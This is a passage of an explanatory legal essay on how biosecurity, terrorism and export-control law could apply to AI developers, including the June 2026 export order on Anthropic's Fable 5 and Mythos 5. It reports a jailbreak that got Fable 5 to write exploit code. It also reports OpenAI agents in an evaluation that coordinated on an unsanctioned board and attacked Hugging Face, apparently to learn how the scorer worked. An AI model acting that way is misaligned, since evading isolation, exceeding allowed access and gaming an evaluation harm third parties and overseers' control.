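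The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and came more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that has a "substantial risk" of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it evade a vaccine, and recreating an extinct agent. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against such work, welcomes the policy and reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

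If a project could "potentially" lead to one of these outcomes, a new review body must confirm that it isn't prohibited. The head of each project must state in writing which category it falls into before applying for funding. If she later realises that the project may have become prohibited, she must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise the problem can lose her grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years, and the government may treat her violation as her university's too. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) warns institutions that a wrong certification could also expose them to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which penalises those who defraud the government.

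The policy replaces lists of pathogens with a judgment about risk, which makes sense because lists miss new organisms. But scientists who could once look up whether anthrax was on a list now have to predict what their experiments might do and hope that an auditor agrees. Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology wants the country to invest in safe laboratories instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat disease.

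Agencies were supposed to issue detailed guidance within 120 days, or by mid-November. As of 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, showed no such guidance from NIH, and the research was still paused. Some scientists have therefore been waiting well over a year for a final decision about their work.

### What would carry over to AI

Personal vetting would be the easiest part of bioterrorism law to apply to AI. Congress could make it a crime for a restricted person to have access to the weights of a listed model, and require the FBI to assess everyone else with access. The statute would need few changes, but the effect would be larger than in biology because AI companies employ so many foreign citizens. Vetting could also miss an insider like Bruce Ivins, the Army researcher who the FBI concluded had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, because a database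 check finds past convictions but can't reveal a trusted employee's intentions.

Governments could also list controlled models, though it would be hard to define what counts as a copy. Congress addressed a similar problem in the U.S. Code's smallpox provision, which covers the virus and any derivative of its main form that shares more than 85% of its gene sequence. Unauthorised possession carries at least 25 years in prison. A similar rule for model weights would cover a lightly retrained copy of a listed model. It would not cover a new model trained on the listed model's answers, which might have many of the same abilities but entirely different weights.

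The possession offence would be much harder to adapt to AI. Very few people have a reason to keep plague, so it makes sense to ask a defendant for one, but almost anyone who had downloaded a general-purpose model could name a peaceful purpose. Prosecutors would have to rely on other evidence about the person, and Kurtz's case suggests that they may start with people who look strange.

Registration depends on having a physical object to register. Butler could count his vials and notice that 30 were gone, but a count wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a file of model weights. The select agent rules have a similar gap, since they don't cover a file containing the smallpox genome, which has been public since the 1990s. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the rules cover synthetic genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but only whole genomes. The government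 can leave the file unregulated because it can put checks on the suppliers that anyone making the virus would need. From July 2027, NIH will require the scientists it funds to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power needed to run a model, which users can rent or, for smaller models, already own.

The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new organisms, unless a country or institution of concern is involved. A White House group will monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

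The gain-of-function ban works through grants, so a similar ban would also have much less effect on AI research. Privately funded gain-of-function research is still legal, and according to the policy, stopping it would require a new statute. Most pathogen research depends on public money, so a funding ban stops much of it. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government that wanted to stop their research would need a law that applied to them directly.

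## Whether terrorism law could reach AI developers

Terrorism law already applies to private companies and their staff. But the United States and Britain define terrorism by what people do and why they do it, so an AI model can't meet either definition just by being powerful. A prosecutor would have to connect its developer to an attack.

### What the definitions require

The U.S. Code defines terrorism as criminal acts that are violent or dangerous to human life and that appear intended to intimidate civilians, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect a government's conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping. Whether the acts count as international or domestic terrorism depends mainly on where they happen. Neither definition creates an offence. The domestic one probably matters more to people who protest against AI than to people who build it.

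Prison sentences can be much longer for a "federal crime of terrorism", a separate term that covers only offences meant to coerce a government or retaliate against it. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 113B—Terrorism* (2017) lists dozens of qualifying offences, including two computer crimes. One is breaking into a computer to get classified or nuclear secrets and then keeping them or passing them on. The other is deliberately damaging computers with code or commands. This second crime qualifies only if the damage disrupts medical care, injures someone, threatens public health or safety, affects a government computer used for justice, defence or national security, or affects at least ten computers within a year; financial loss alone is not enough.

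Locking a hospital's files for ransom does not count as terrorism, even if a patient dies, but it would if the criminals did it to make the government release a prisoner.

Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* covers more kinds of act but requires a narrower motive. It includes serious violence, serious damage to property, danger to life or public safety, and action designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system, so shutting down a tax office's computers could be terrorism even if nobody was in danger. But the attacker must aim to influence a government or intimidate the public, and act to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

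If an attacker uses firearms or explosives, the Act doesn't require prosecutors to prove an aim of influencing a government or intimidating the public, although they still have to prove the attacker's cause. Parliament could add AI to this exception, but that would change little for developers, because someone would still have to use the model for serious violence or disruption.

### Adding AI to the list of weapons of mass destruction

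Software also falls outside the American criminal definition of a weapon of mass destruction, because all four types of weapon it lists are physical. A grenade meets the definition, but an AI model used to shut down a city's power would not, even though the shutdown might kill more people.

Congress has changed the list before, replacing "a disease organism" with the broader "biological agent, toxin, or vector" in 2002. It could add a fifth entry for AI, but the wording would determine which models it covered. The entries for chemicals and radiation depend on what the weapon's maker designed or intended it to do. Similar wording would cover a model trained to attack power stations but not general-purpose models such as Claude. An entry for any model "capable of" causing mass deaths would also cover general-purpose models and the businesses that use them for routine work.

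Even then, building the model would remain legal, because the offence covers only using a weapon of mass destruction, or threatening, attempting or conspiring to use one. Congress would need to ban production separately. It could model the ban on the law on anti-aircraft missiles, which makes it a crime to knowingly produce, acquire, transfer or possess one without government authority or a government contract, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. An AI version would let companies build the listed models only for the government or with its permission. The missile law exempts rockets not designed as weapons, and AI companies would ask for a similar exemption.

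### Offences that could reach a developer

Material support is probably the offence that should worry developers most. The American criminal code has two versions, in sections 2339A and 2339B. Section 2339A makes it a crime to provide support to anyone, knowing or intending that it will be used to prepare or carry out one of a long list of offences, including federal crimes of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Section 2339B covers support for a designated foreign terrorist organisation and carries up to 20 years. The supporter must know that the group is designated or that it engages in terrorism, but need not know about any planned attack. Under either section, the sentence can be life if a death results.

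"Support" means almost any service or property, "tangible or intangible", except medicine and religious materials. Model weights are probably intangible property, and answering questions through a hosted model is probably a service. Section 2339B also applies to a foreign developer who helps a group abroad and later enters the United States.

Another offence, in section 842(p), is distributing information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, either intending it to be used for a federal crime of violence or giving it to a particular person while knowing that they plan such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. In 2020 Jarrett Smith, an American soldier, pleaded guilty to this offence after sending bomb-making instructions online, including to an undercover FBI agent. An AI company whose chatbot occasionally gives out similar instructions has neither the intent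 nor the knowledge. However, the definition of a weapon of mass destruction in section 842(p) comes from the list described above. If Congress added AI to that list, a guide to training the listed kind of AI would become information about making a weapon of mass destruction, though distributing it would still be an offence only with the required intent or knowledge.

British law can punish people who have no violent intent. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, or to view it online, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. A defendant can avoid conviction with a reasonable excuse, such as journalism, academic research, or having no reason to believe that the material contained such information. Once the defendant has produced enough evidence of an excuse, the prosecution has to disprove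 it.

In *R v G* (2009) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the information must by its nature give practical help to terrorists. A train timetable doesn't count, although a bomber might find one useful. A general-purpose model is probably more like the timetable, but a model retrained on bomb manuals would be more like a manual, even though nobody could read it directly.

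Section 58 is a more realistic problem for people who test models for safety. A tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb, and saves the answer, has a document that the offence plainly covers. At a university she could rely on the exception for academic research. At a company she would have to argue that her work is also a reasonable excuse, which she can do because the Act's list of excuses isn't exhaustive. A jury would probably agree, but she might want written assurance before she starts.

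### Two Supreme Court cases

The leading case on material support is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Humanitarian Law Project, a human-rights group, and its president, Ralph Fertig, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a designated terrorist organisation, to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations. The group and Fertig feared prosecution, so they sued in 1998 to challenge the material-support law.

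They lost by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts held that Congress had required knowledge about the group, not an intent to further its violence. He reasoned that even peaceful help could serve terrorism, because the PKK could use its legal skills to manipulate and disrupt negotiations, could move relief money to its fighters, and could appear more legitimate. The three dissenters would have required proof that the speaker knew or intended that the help would assist terrorist acts.

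An engineer who helped a designated group set up an AI model to translate its appeals for humanitarian aid would be in much the same position as Fertig, and her good intentions would not be a defence. But the Court also said that the law lets people speak independently about such groups, and restricts speech only when the speaker directs it to a group or coordinates it with one. A developer who releases a model publicly has not directed it to any particular group. That is probably the developer's best defence, although the Court left harder cases undecided.

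In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a civil lawsuit over a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group recruit and raise funds on their platforms. A 2016 law lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance".

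The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrongdoing. The companies knew that Islamic State used their services, but they had treated it like any other user, and nothing connected the platforms to this attack. The Court compared creating a social-media platform with creating email or mobile phones. It also found no duty to cut off customers who use a communication service for illegal purposes.

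*Taamneh* is reassuring for AI developers, but it doesn't fit their situation exactly. The Court thought the platforms had mostly failed to act, whereas training and publishing a model is plainly an action. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”* argues that the Court was wrong to describe the platforms this way, because their algorithms recommended the content.

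*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a later case, helps developers more. Mexico sued American gun makers because their guns kept reaching drug cartels. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies, even though they had actively produced and sold the guns. Knowing that some dealers would sell to traffickers didn't make the companies participants in those sales.

*Taamneh* also did not change the criminal law on material support, because the 2016 law only allows people to sue for damages. *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, suggests that the ruling could clarify what aiding and abetting means in any statute that doesn't define it. But Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the decision narrow in important respects, according to Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting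 ISIS*.

### One attack and three developers

Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a capable AI model. A designated terrorist group downloads them, retrains the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and uses it to take over the controls of a water utility. The water becomes poisonous and people die. The attackers have probably committed a federal crime of terrorism if they meant to coerce a government. The developer's legal position depends mainly on what it knew and whom it helped.

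**The developer knew nothing about the group.** It is very unlikely to have committed any of these crimes, because it didn't knowingly provide anything to a terrorist organisation and didn't know or intend that anyone would use its model for an attack. Like any company with millions of users, it probably knew that some of them would be criminals. After *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, that knowledge isn't enough for a victim's family to win a lawsuit for aiding terrorism. The family might still sue for negligence under state law, which is less settled.

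If the FBI warned a developer after a terrorist group had downloaded its model, the company could do little, because it can't recall the copy. Leaving the file online for everyone else would probably not be a new act of support for the group.

The hardest case is one in which FBI agents warn the company, before it releases a new model, that the group is using the old one and waiting for the new one, and the company releases it anyway. A prosecutor would argue that the company knew what the group was, knew it would get the file, and provided it with property. Under *Humanitarian Law Project*, the company could not defend itself by saying it meant no harm. It would answer that it provided the model to the public, not "to" the group, and that it coordinated with nobody. The company's argument seems better, but no Supreme Court decision settles the question. If the FBI had also described the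 planned attack on the water utility, the company would face greater legal risk, because section 2339A requires only knowledge of how the support will be used.

The Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate section 2339B, so the government could act before an attack. If it tried to block the release of model weights this way, the judge would probably have to consider whether weights are speech, which no court has decided.

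A company that keeps its model on its own servers would have a much weaker defence. If officials identified the group's account and the company kept answering the group's questions, the company would be knowingly providing a service to a particular terrorist organisation. The court in *Taamneh* found no general duty to cut off such customers, but that was a civil case about aiding one attack, and section 2339B doesn't require a link to any attack. In Britain, staff who found evidence of a planned attack in the chat logs would also have to tell the police, unless they had a reasonable excuse for not doing so.

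**The developer gave the group direct help.** An engineer who knowingly retrains the model for the group, or shows its members how to do it, has given "training", "expert advice" or a "service". She is guilty under section 2339B even if she thinks the group has a lawful use for the model, and she could go to prison for life if her help results in someone's death. Her employer could be guilty too if she acted as part of her job and at least partly for its benefit. In 2022 the French cement maker Lafarge pleaded guilty under the same law to conspiring to support Islamic State and another group, which it had paid to keep a factory in Syria running. It agreed to pay about $778 million.

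The law is less clear about help that looks like routine technical support. If the engineer answers a question on a public forum from someone using a false name, she doesn't know whom she is helping and has probably committed no crime. If the questioner then mentions the group, she should stop answering.

### Could an AI system be a terrorist?

Researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, have raised the possibility that an AI system could itself be the danger. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) mostly describes terrorists using AI for propaganda, drones and planning, but its last section considers AI as an "uncontrolled weapon or 'terrorist'". It concludes that highly capable AI could become a source of terror, "though not necessarily ideologically motivated".

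That qualification is a serious problem for the label. British law requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Cook and colleagues use a looser definition in their glossary, allowing "other objectives", but they still describe terrorists as people who create fear to send a message. A system that killed thousands while pursuing some technical goal would be a catastrophe, as a dam failure can be, but not necessarily terrorism.

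Under American law, an act of terrorism must *appear* intended to intimidate or coerce, so a court might not need to decide whether an AI system has real intentions. But the act must also violate criminal law, which applies to people and organisations. The terrorism chapter defines a "person" as an individual or entity that can hold an interest in property, which an AI system currently can't do. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, made a similar point in 2024 after talking to chatbots that posed as extremists. He wrote that only human beings can commit terrorism offences, and that it is hard to identify who would be legally responsible for what a chatbot says.

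The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a useful test case because no human ordered it. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the company's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

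The incident fails nearly every part of the legal tests for terrorism, even though hundreds of agents secretly coordinated to attack a target. The agents made no apparent attempt to frighten the public or influence a government, and METR's account of their motive involves no political cause. Nothing suggests that they endangered anyone's life. Ordinary computer-crime law fits better, though it too would require prosecutors to find a person or company with the necessary intent or knowledge.

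The case would be much harder if the agents had threatened to shut down hospitals unless Congress repealed a law. The attack would endanger lives and appear intended to coerce a government, so the only missing element would be a person who committed the crime. Congress could remove that requirement, but a court still couldn't punish the agents in any ordinary sense. In practice, calling the agents terrorists would affect the people who built and ran them, whom prosecutors might then accuse of supporting terrorism.

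### Vagueness, guilt by association and chilled publication

Critics of the material-support law argue that terms such as "training", "expert advice" and "service" are too vague for a criminal statute. Roberts answered in *Humanitarian Law Project* that Congress had added definitions. "Training", for example, means teaching a specific skill as opposed to general knowledge. He also pointed out that defendants must know what kind of group they are helping. The distinction between specific skills and general knowledge works fairly well at the extremes. A lecture on neural networks teaches general knowledge, and showing a terrorist group how to retrain a particular model teaches a specific skill. Much of what open-source developers do, such as fixing bugs that strangers report, falls somewhere in between. The Court also declined to say how much coordination turns independent activity into a service.

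The objection about guilt by association is older. In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed the government to punish members of a group that advocated violent revolution only if they knew of its illegal aims and specifically intended to bring them about. *Political Speech in the 21st Century* (Heins, 2013) describes how Roberts declined to apply that case because it concerned only membership. The government answers that Americans may still join a designated group and praise it, as long as they don't give it support. Congress also found that such groups are so tainted by their crimes that any contribution furthers those crimes. Critics can fairly reply that the right to join a group is worth little if members can't do anything for it.

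The most important objection for AI developers is that the law could discourage publication even if nobody goes to prison. A company can't check everyone who downloads a file, so its lawyers may decide that it is safest not to release it. Developers have a good defense under current law, because section 2339B applies only if they know whom they are supporting. But an official could put a developer at risk by sending a warning that provides this knowledge. Something similar happened to cryptographers in 1977, when a letter with no legal force kept two students from presenting their own papers.

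The government would reply that a company shouldn't be able to ignore a credible warning about a terrorist group, and that officials often can't reveal how they know. The Supreme Court is sympathetic to this argument. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, it gave weight to the government's factual conclusions, partly because judges lack expertise in national security and evidence about terrorists is hard to get. Extending the same trust to claims about AI may be a mistake, since Senator Warner's account of the Mythos test went far beyond what officials later confirmed.

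A foreign group that the Secretary of State designates as a terrorist organisation has 30 days to ask a court to review the decision. A developer who receives an informal warning has no comparable procedure. Congress could fix this by requiring officials to issue a formal order that the developer can challenge, or by stating that publishing a model openly doesn't count as supporting a particular group. The second option would protect open-weight developers better, but it would also protect a company that published a model knowing that terrorists were waiting for it.

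## Export controls on AI models and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

The United States has put AI models under export control twice. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a general rule for model weights, which no company ever had to obey. In June 2026 the Trump administration sent a letter to Anthropic, and two models went offline worldwide the same evening.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

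The Commerce Department announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added the weights of the most advanced models to the Commerce Control List, under entry 4E091.

The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, and officials used the total as a rough measure of a model's capability. The threshold was about double what developers had used to train the best models of the time, so the rule affected no existing model.

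Exporting these weights to any country required a licence. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could mostly receive them under an exception if they stored the weights securely. Officials would normally refuse a licence for anyone else. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad, if it used chips subject to American export controls.

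The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on "widely used benchmarks". It makes little sense to require a licence for a model no better than one that anyone can download for free. But the second exemption also meant that a Chinese company could loosen American controls by releasing a stronger open-weight model.

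The rule exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the 19 favoured places. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at an American laboratory could therefore have kept working with the weights, although a visiting researcher might not have qualified. The exemption depended on where the engineer's employer had its headquarters rather than on her citizenship, which would have mattered under the usual deemed-export rule.

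Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. The entry stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, but nobody needed a licence under it.

### What the November 2026 rule controls instead

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the replacement on 15 November (BIS, 2026). Unusually, it added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

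The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and deleted 4E091, along with the claim over weights trained abroad. No other entry for model weights replaced 4E091.

The new rule mainly controls chips. American law already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could rent the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 760 high-end chips, using the conversion in Perkins Coie's account of the older rule. The rule also requires licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to Indonesia,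 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

Like the Diffusion Rule, the data-centre control depends on where a company is headquartered, not on its employees' nationality. It doesn't restrict a Chinese engineer at an American company, but a British engineer at a Chinese company's Singapore office could lose access to the computers she uses to train models.

The rule could still affect access to models indirectly. Under its preamble, computing power is "for" a Chinese company if a data centre's customer uses it to train models for that company or provide models to it. An American AI developer that rents a data centre in Norway and sells its chatbot to a Chinese firm could therefore create a licensing problem for the centre's chip supplier.

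### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of companies that use it to find and fix software flaws.

Anthropic received an order about both models at 5.21pm Washington time on a Friday in June 2026 (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The order was an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and The Straits Times published its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to get a licence before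 it gave either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The letter didn't require a shutdown, and its rule applied only to foreigners, so American customers could lawfully have kept using both models. In Britain, the AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing them.

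The letter also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Those on work visas now needed a government licence to use Mythos 5, even if they had helped to train it, although the Diffusion Rule would have exempted them. The effect on staff with green cards is less clear. Lutnick wrote "foreign person", which in export law excludes permanent residents and refugees, but Anthropic's announcement referred to "foreign nationals", which would include them. An employer facing criminal penalties has good reason to choose the stricter reading.

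### The jailbreak and Anthropic's objection

The government has never publicly explained the order. The fullest account of the reason is in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The letter came after officials learned of Amazon's report.

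Anthropic called the response disproportionate. It said that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every frontier company from releasing new models. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to the government that month also objected, arguing that attackers could get similar help from other models.

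Anthropic later tested this claim on the flaws in Amazon's report. It found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. The models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had much to gain from the result. But other laboratories could check the comparison if they had Amazon's report, and Anthropic would have been foolish to invent the result when Amazon's researchers could contradict it.

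The best argument for the order is that the jailbreak might have led to public access to abilities that Anthropic itself considered dangerous. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. An official who had just learned that someone had got past one safeguard couldn't know whether the rest would hold. That uncertainty could justify a restriction for a few days while experts investigated. But it doesn't explain why the restriction depended on nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

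### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to Mayer Brown lawyers writing on Mondaq, it let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempted the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the partners included more than a hundred companies and some government agencies.

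The exemption didn't cover Fable 5, so Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back first. That is reasonable if the government trusts the organisations using it. But read literally, the two letters also meant that Anthropic's foreign engineers could work on Mythos 5 while still needing a licence to work on Fable 5, the version designed to be safe for the public.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 initially returned only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic continued to discuss wider access with the government.

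By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. CyberScoop expects this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems, the work the security experts had wanted to protect.

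Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It would:

- give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

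Anthropic presents the safeguards and early access as a continuation of its existing work with the government, while ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* presents them as what the company offered to end the dispute. Both accounts may be true, but with its main product offline, the company had little bargaining power. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. American law does not require AI models to be approved before they go on sale.

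The government may also have pressured other companies. On 26 June another AI developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government about their participation. It called this a short-term step. Nobody reported that it had received an export order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome for Anthropic a "fragile truce".

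### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, and both are awkward fits.

One possible legal basis for the order was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies essential to national security, including by telling a single company that it needs a licence. But the section covers technologies that several agencies have identified together through a process that includes public comment. A court would probably have asked whether the agencies had identified Anthropic's models this way, since the models had been on sale for only three days.

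The other was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but they find no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Such a requirement would cover people with no link to those services, such as a programmer in Toronto. The government could answer that Russian military intelligence can pose as an ordinary customer, though this is true of anything a company sells online.

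The letter also depended on two new readings of the law. It treated an AI model as controlled technology and remote access to the model as an export.

ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. A blueprint for a missile engine is technology because someone needs it to build the engine. In his letter, Lutnick didn't identify an item that anyone needs Fable 5 to develop, produce or use. The Diffusion Rule had avoided part of this problem by giving model weights their own entry, but the government had stopped enforcing the rule by June 2026. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, when it can't have meant language models.

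The remote-access reading is the weaker of the two. Anthropic's customers receive answers, not the model's weights, and the bureau said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. WilmerHale quotes the bureau's earlier reasoning that a provider of computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website after the June letters.

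The bureau had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access to controlled items. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and the bureau's support for it suggests that the bureau didn't already have this power.

The government could reasonably reply that a model, unlike a rented computer, can give its user an exploit and not just processing power. What Anthropic's servers send to users could therefore include technical information that the law controls. This argument is much stronger than the claim that the model itself is technology, but it would support controls on dangerous answers rather than on all use of the model, which includes harmless requests such as a novelist in Toronto asking for help with a plot.

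### When a model's answer is the export

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes a similar argument. Controlled information is defined by its content, regardless of who wrote it, so a detailed design for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer or a chatbot produced it.

The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models can already produce export-controlled information. It worked with a specialist who had analysed for the State Department which items count as arms, and asked models from four leading American developers about several categories on the Munitions List. Without jailbreaks, every model answered plain questions with information that would probably be controlled in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't show whether they would help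 anyone build a weapon.

Much of what a chatbot says is already public and therefore exempt from export controls. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, much as Howard Morland did with the hydrogen bomb. An answer also doesn't count as published just because anyone could have asked the question, since the model sends it only to the person who asked.

If a model's answer is subject to export controls, someone has to be its exporter. A user in China who asks the question is the recipient, so he can't be the exporter. Just Security concludes that for a closed model the exporter must be the company, which decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The company would face strict civil liability, meaning that the government wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to break the law. The company wouldn't automatically be excused even if a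 user had tricked the model.

A company could hardly comply with this perfectly. Classifying one technical document can take an expert hours, and whether sharing it requires a licence depends on who receives it. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in Texas, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Moscow. The company often doesn't know where its users are or what passports they hold. If it blocked every topic on the control lists, it would lose engineers, students and researchers who have ordinary reasons to ask.

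Deemed exports inside AI laboratories get less attention, but they affect staff most directly. Employees often use models before the company has added safeguards. If a foreign engineer asks such a model about radar and gets a controlled answer, her employer may have exported it to her home country without anyone noticing. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. These would include screening and training staff and keeping detailed logs of what they ask internal models. This is far less drastic than excluding foreign staff, but employers would keep a record of their foreign engineers' questions partly in case the government wants to see it.

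Neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on any of this when Just Security published its argument. The June letter didn't provide it either, because Lutnick restricted access to whole models without saying which of their answers worried him.

### Penalties and the Legion lawsuit

Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties. Under ECRA, the maximum penalty for a wilful violation is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. An engineer who read the letter and then deliberately gave a colleague on a work visa access to Mythos 5 would have risked the same maximum prison term as someone who knowingly supports a designated terrorist organisation. Civil fines can reach $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. The department can also take away a company's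 right to export.

These penalties help explain why Anthropic shut down everything instead of trying to sort its users by nationality. A nationality check that was 99% accurate could still have led to very large fines if each foreign user it missed counted as a separate violation.

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, although it was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The company thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Software companies in the 1990s were similarly polite about the officials who decided on their licences.

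One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal court in Washington. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that AI moves so fast that a company can't catch up after a suspension.

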